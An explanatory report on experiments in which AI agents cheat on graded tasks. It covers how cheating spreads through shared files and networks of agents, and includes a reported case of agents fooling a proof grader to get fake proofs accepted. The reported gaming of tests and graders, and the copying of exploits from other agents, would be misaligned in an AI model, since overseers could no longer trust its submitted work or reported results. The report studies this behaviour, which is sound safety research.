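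Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The AI reviewer read 172 cheating submissions and approved only one, but cheating still spread. The rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it there cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

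Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30 percent did three rounds later. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30. The effect also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem cheated.

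Something similar has happened outside such controlled experiments. tbreak reports on a study of about 100 agents at Google DeepMind that shared a library of mathematical proofs. After the group had honestly solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the group used it to get fake proofs of the other 34 accepted in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or complained, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. It cautions that only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the board, so the board may have had less influence than it seems.

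These results count against teams with a shared memory, including Christiano's "strong HCH", but not against splitting itself, since plain HCH has no common file. Vaid also tested whether the habit of cheating survives a change of context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents who had seen no cheat, 32 percent cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32. Resetting the context therefore removed most of the bad influence that a single long context preserved.

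The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may be very different in ordinary work. But the agents that copied cheats most readily were standard commercial models working under a clear rule against cheating.
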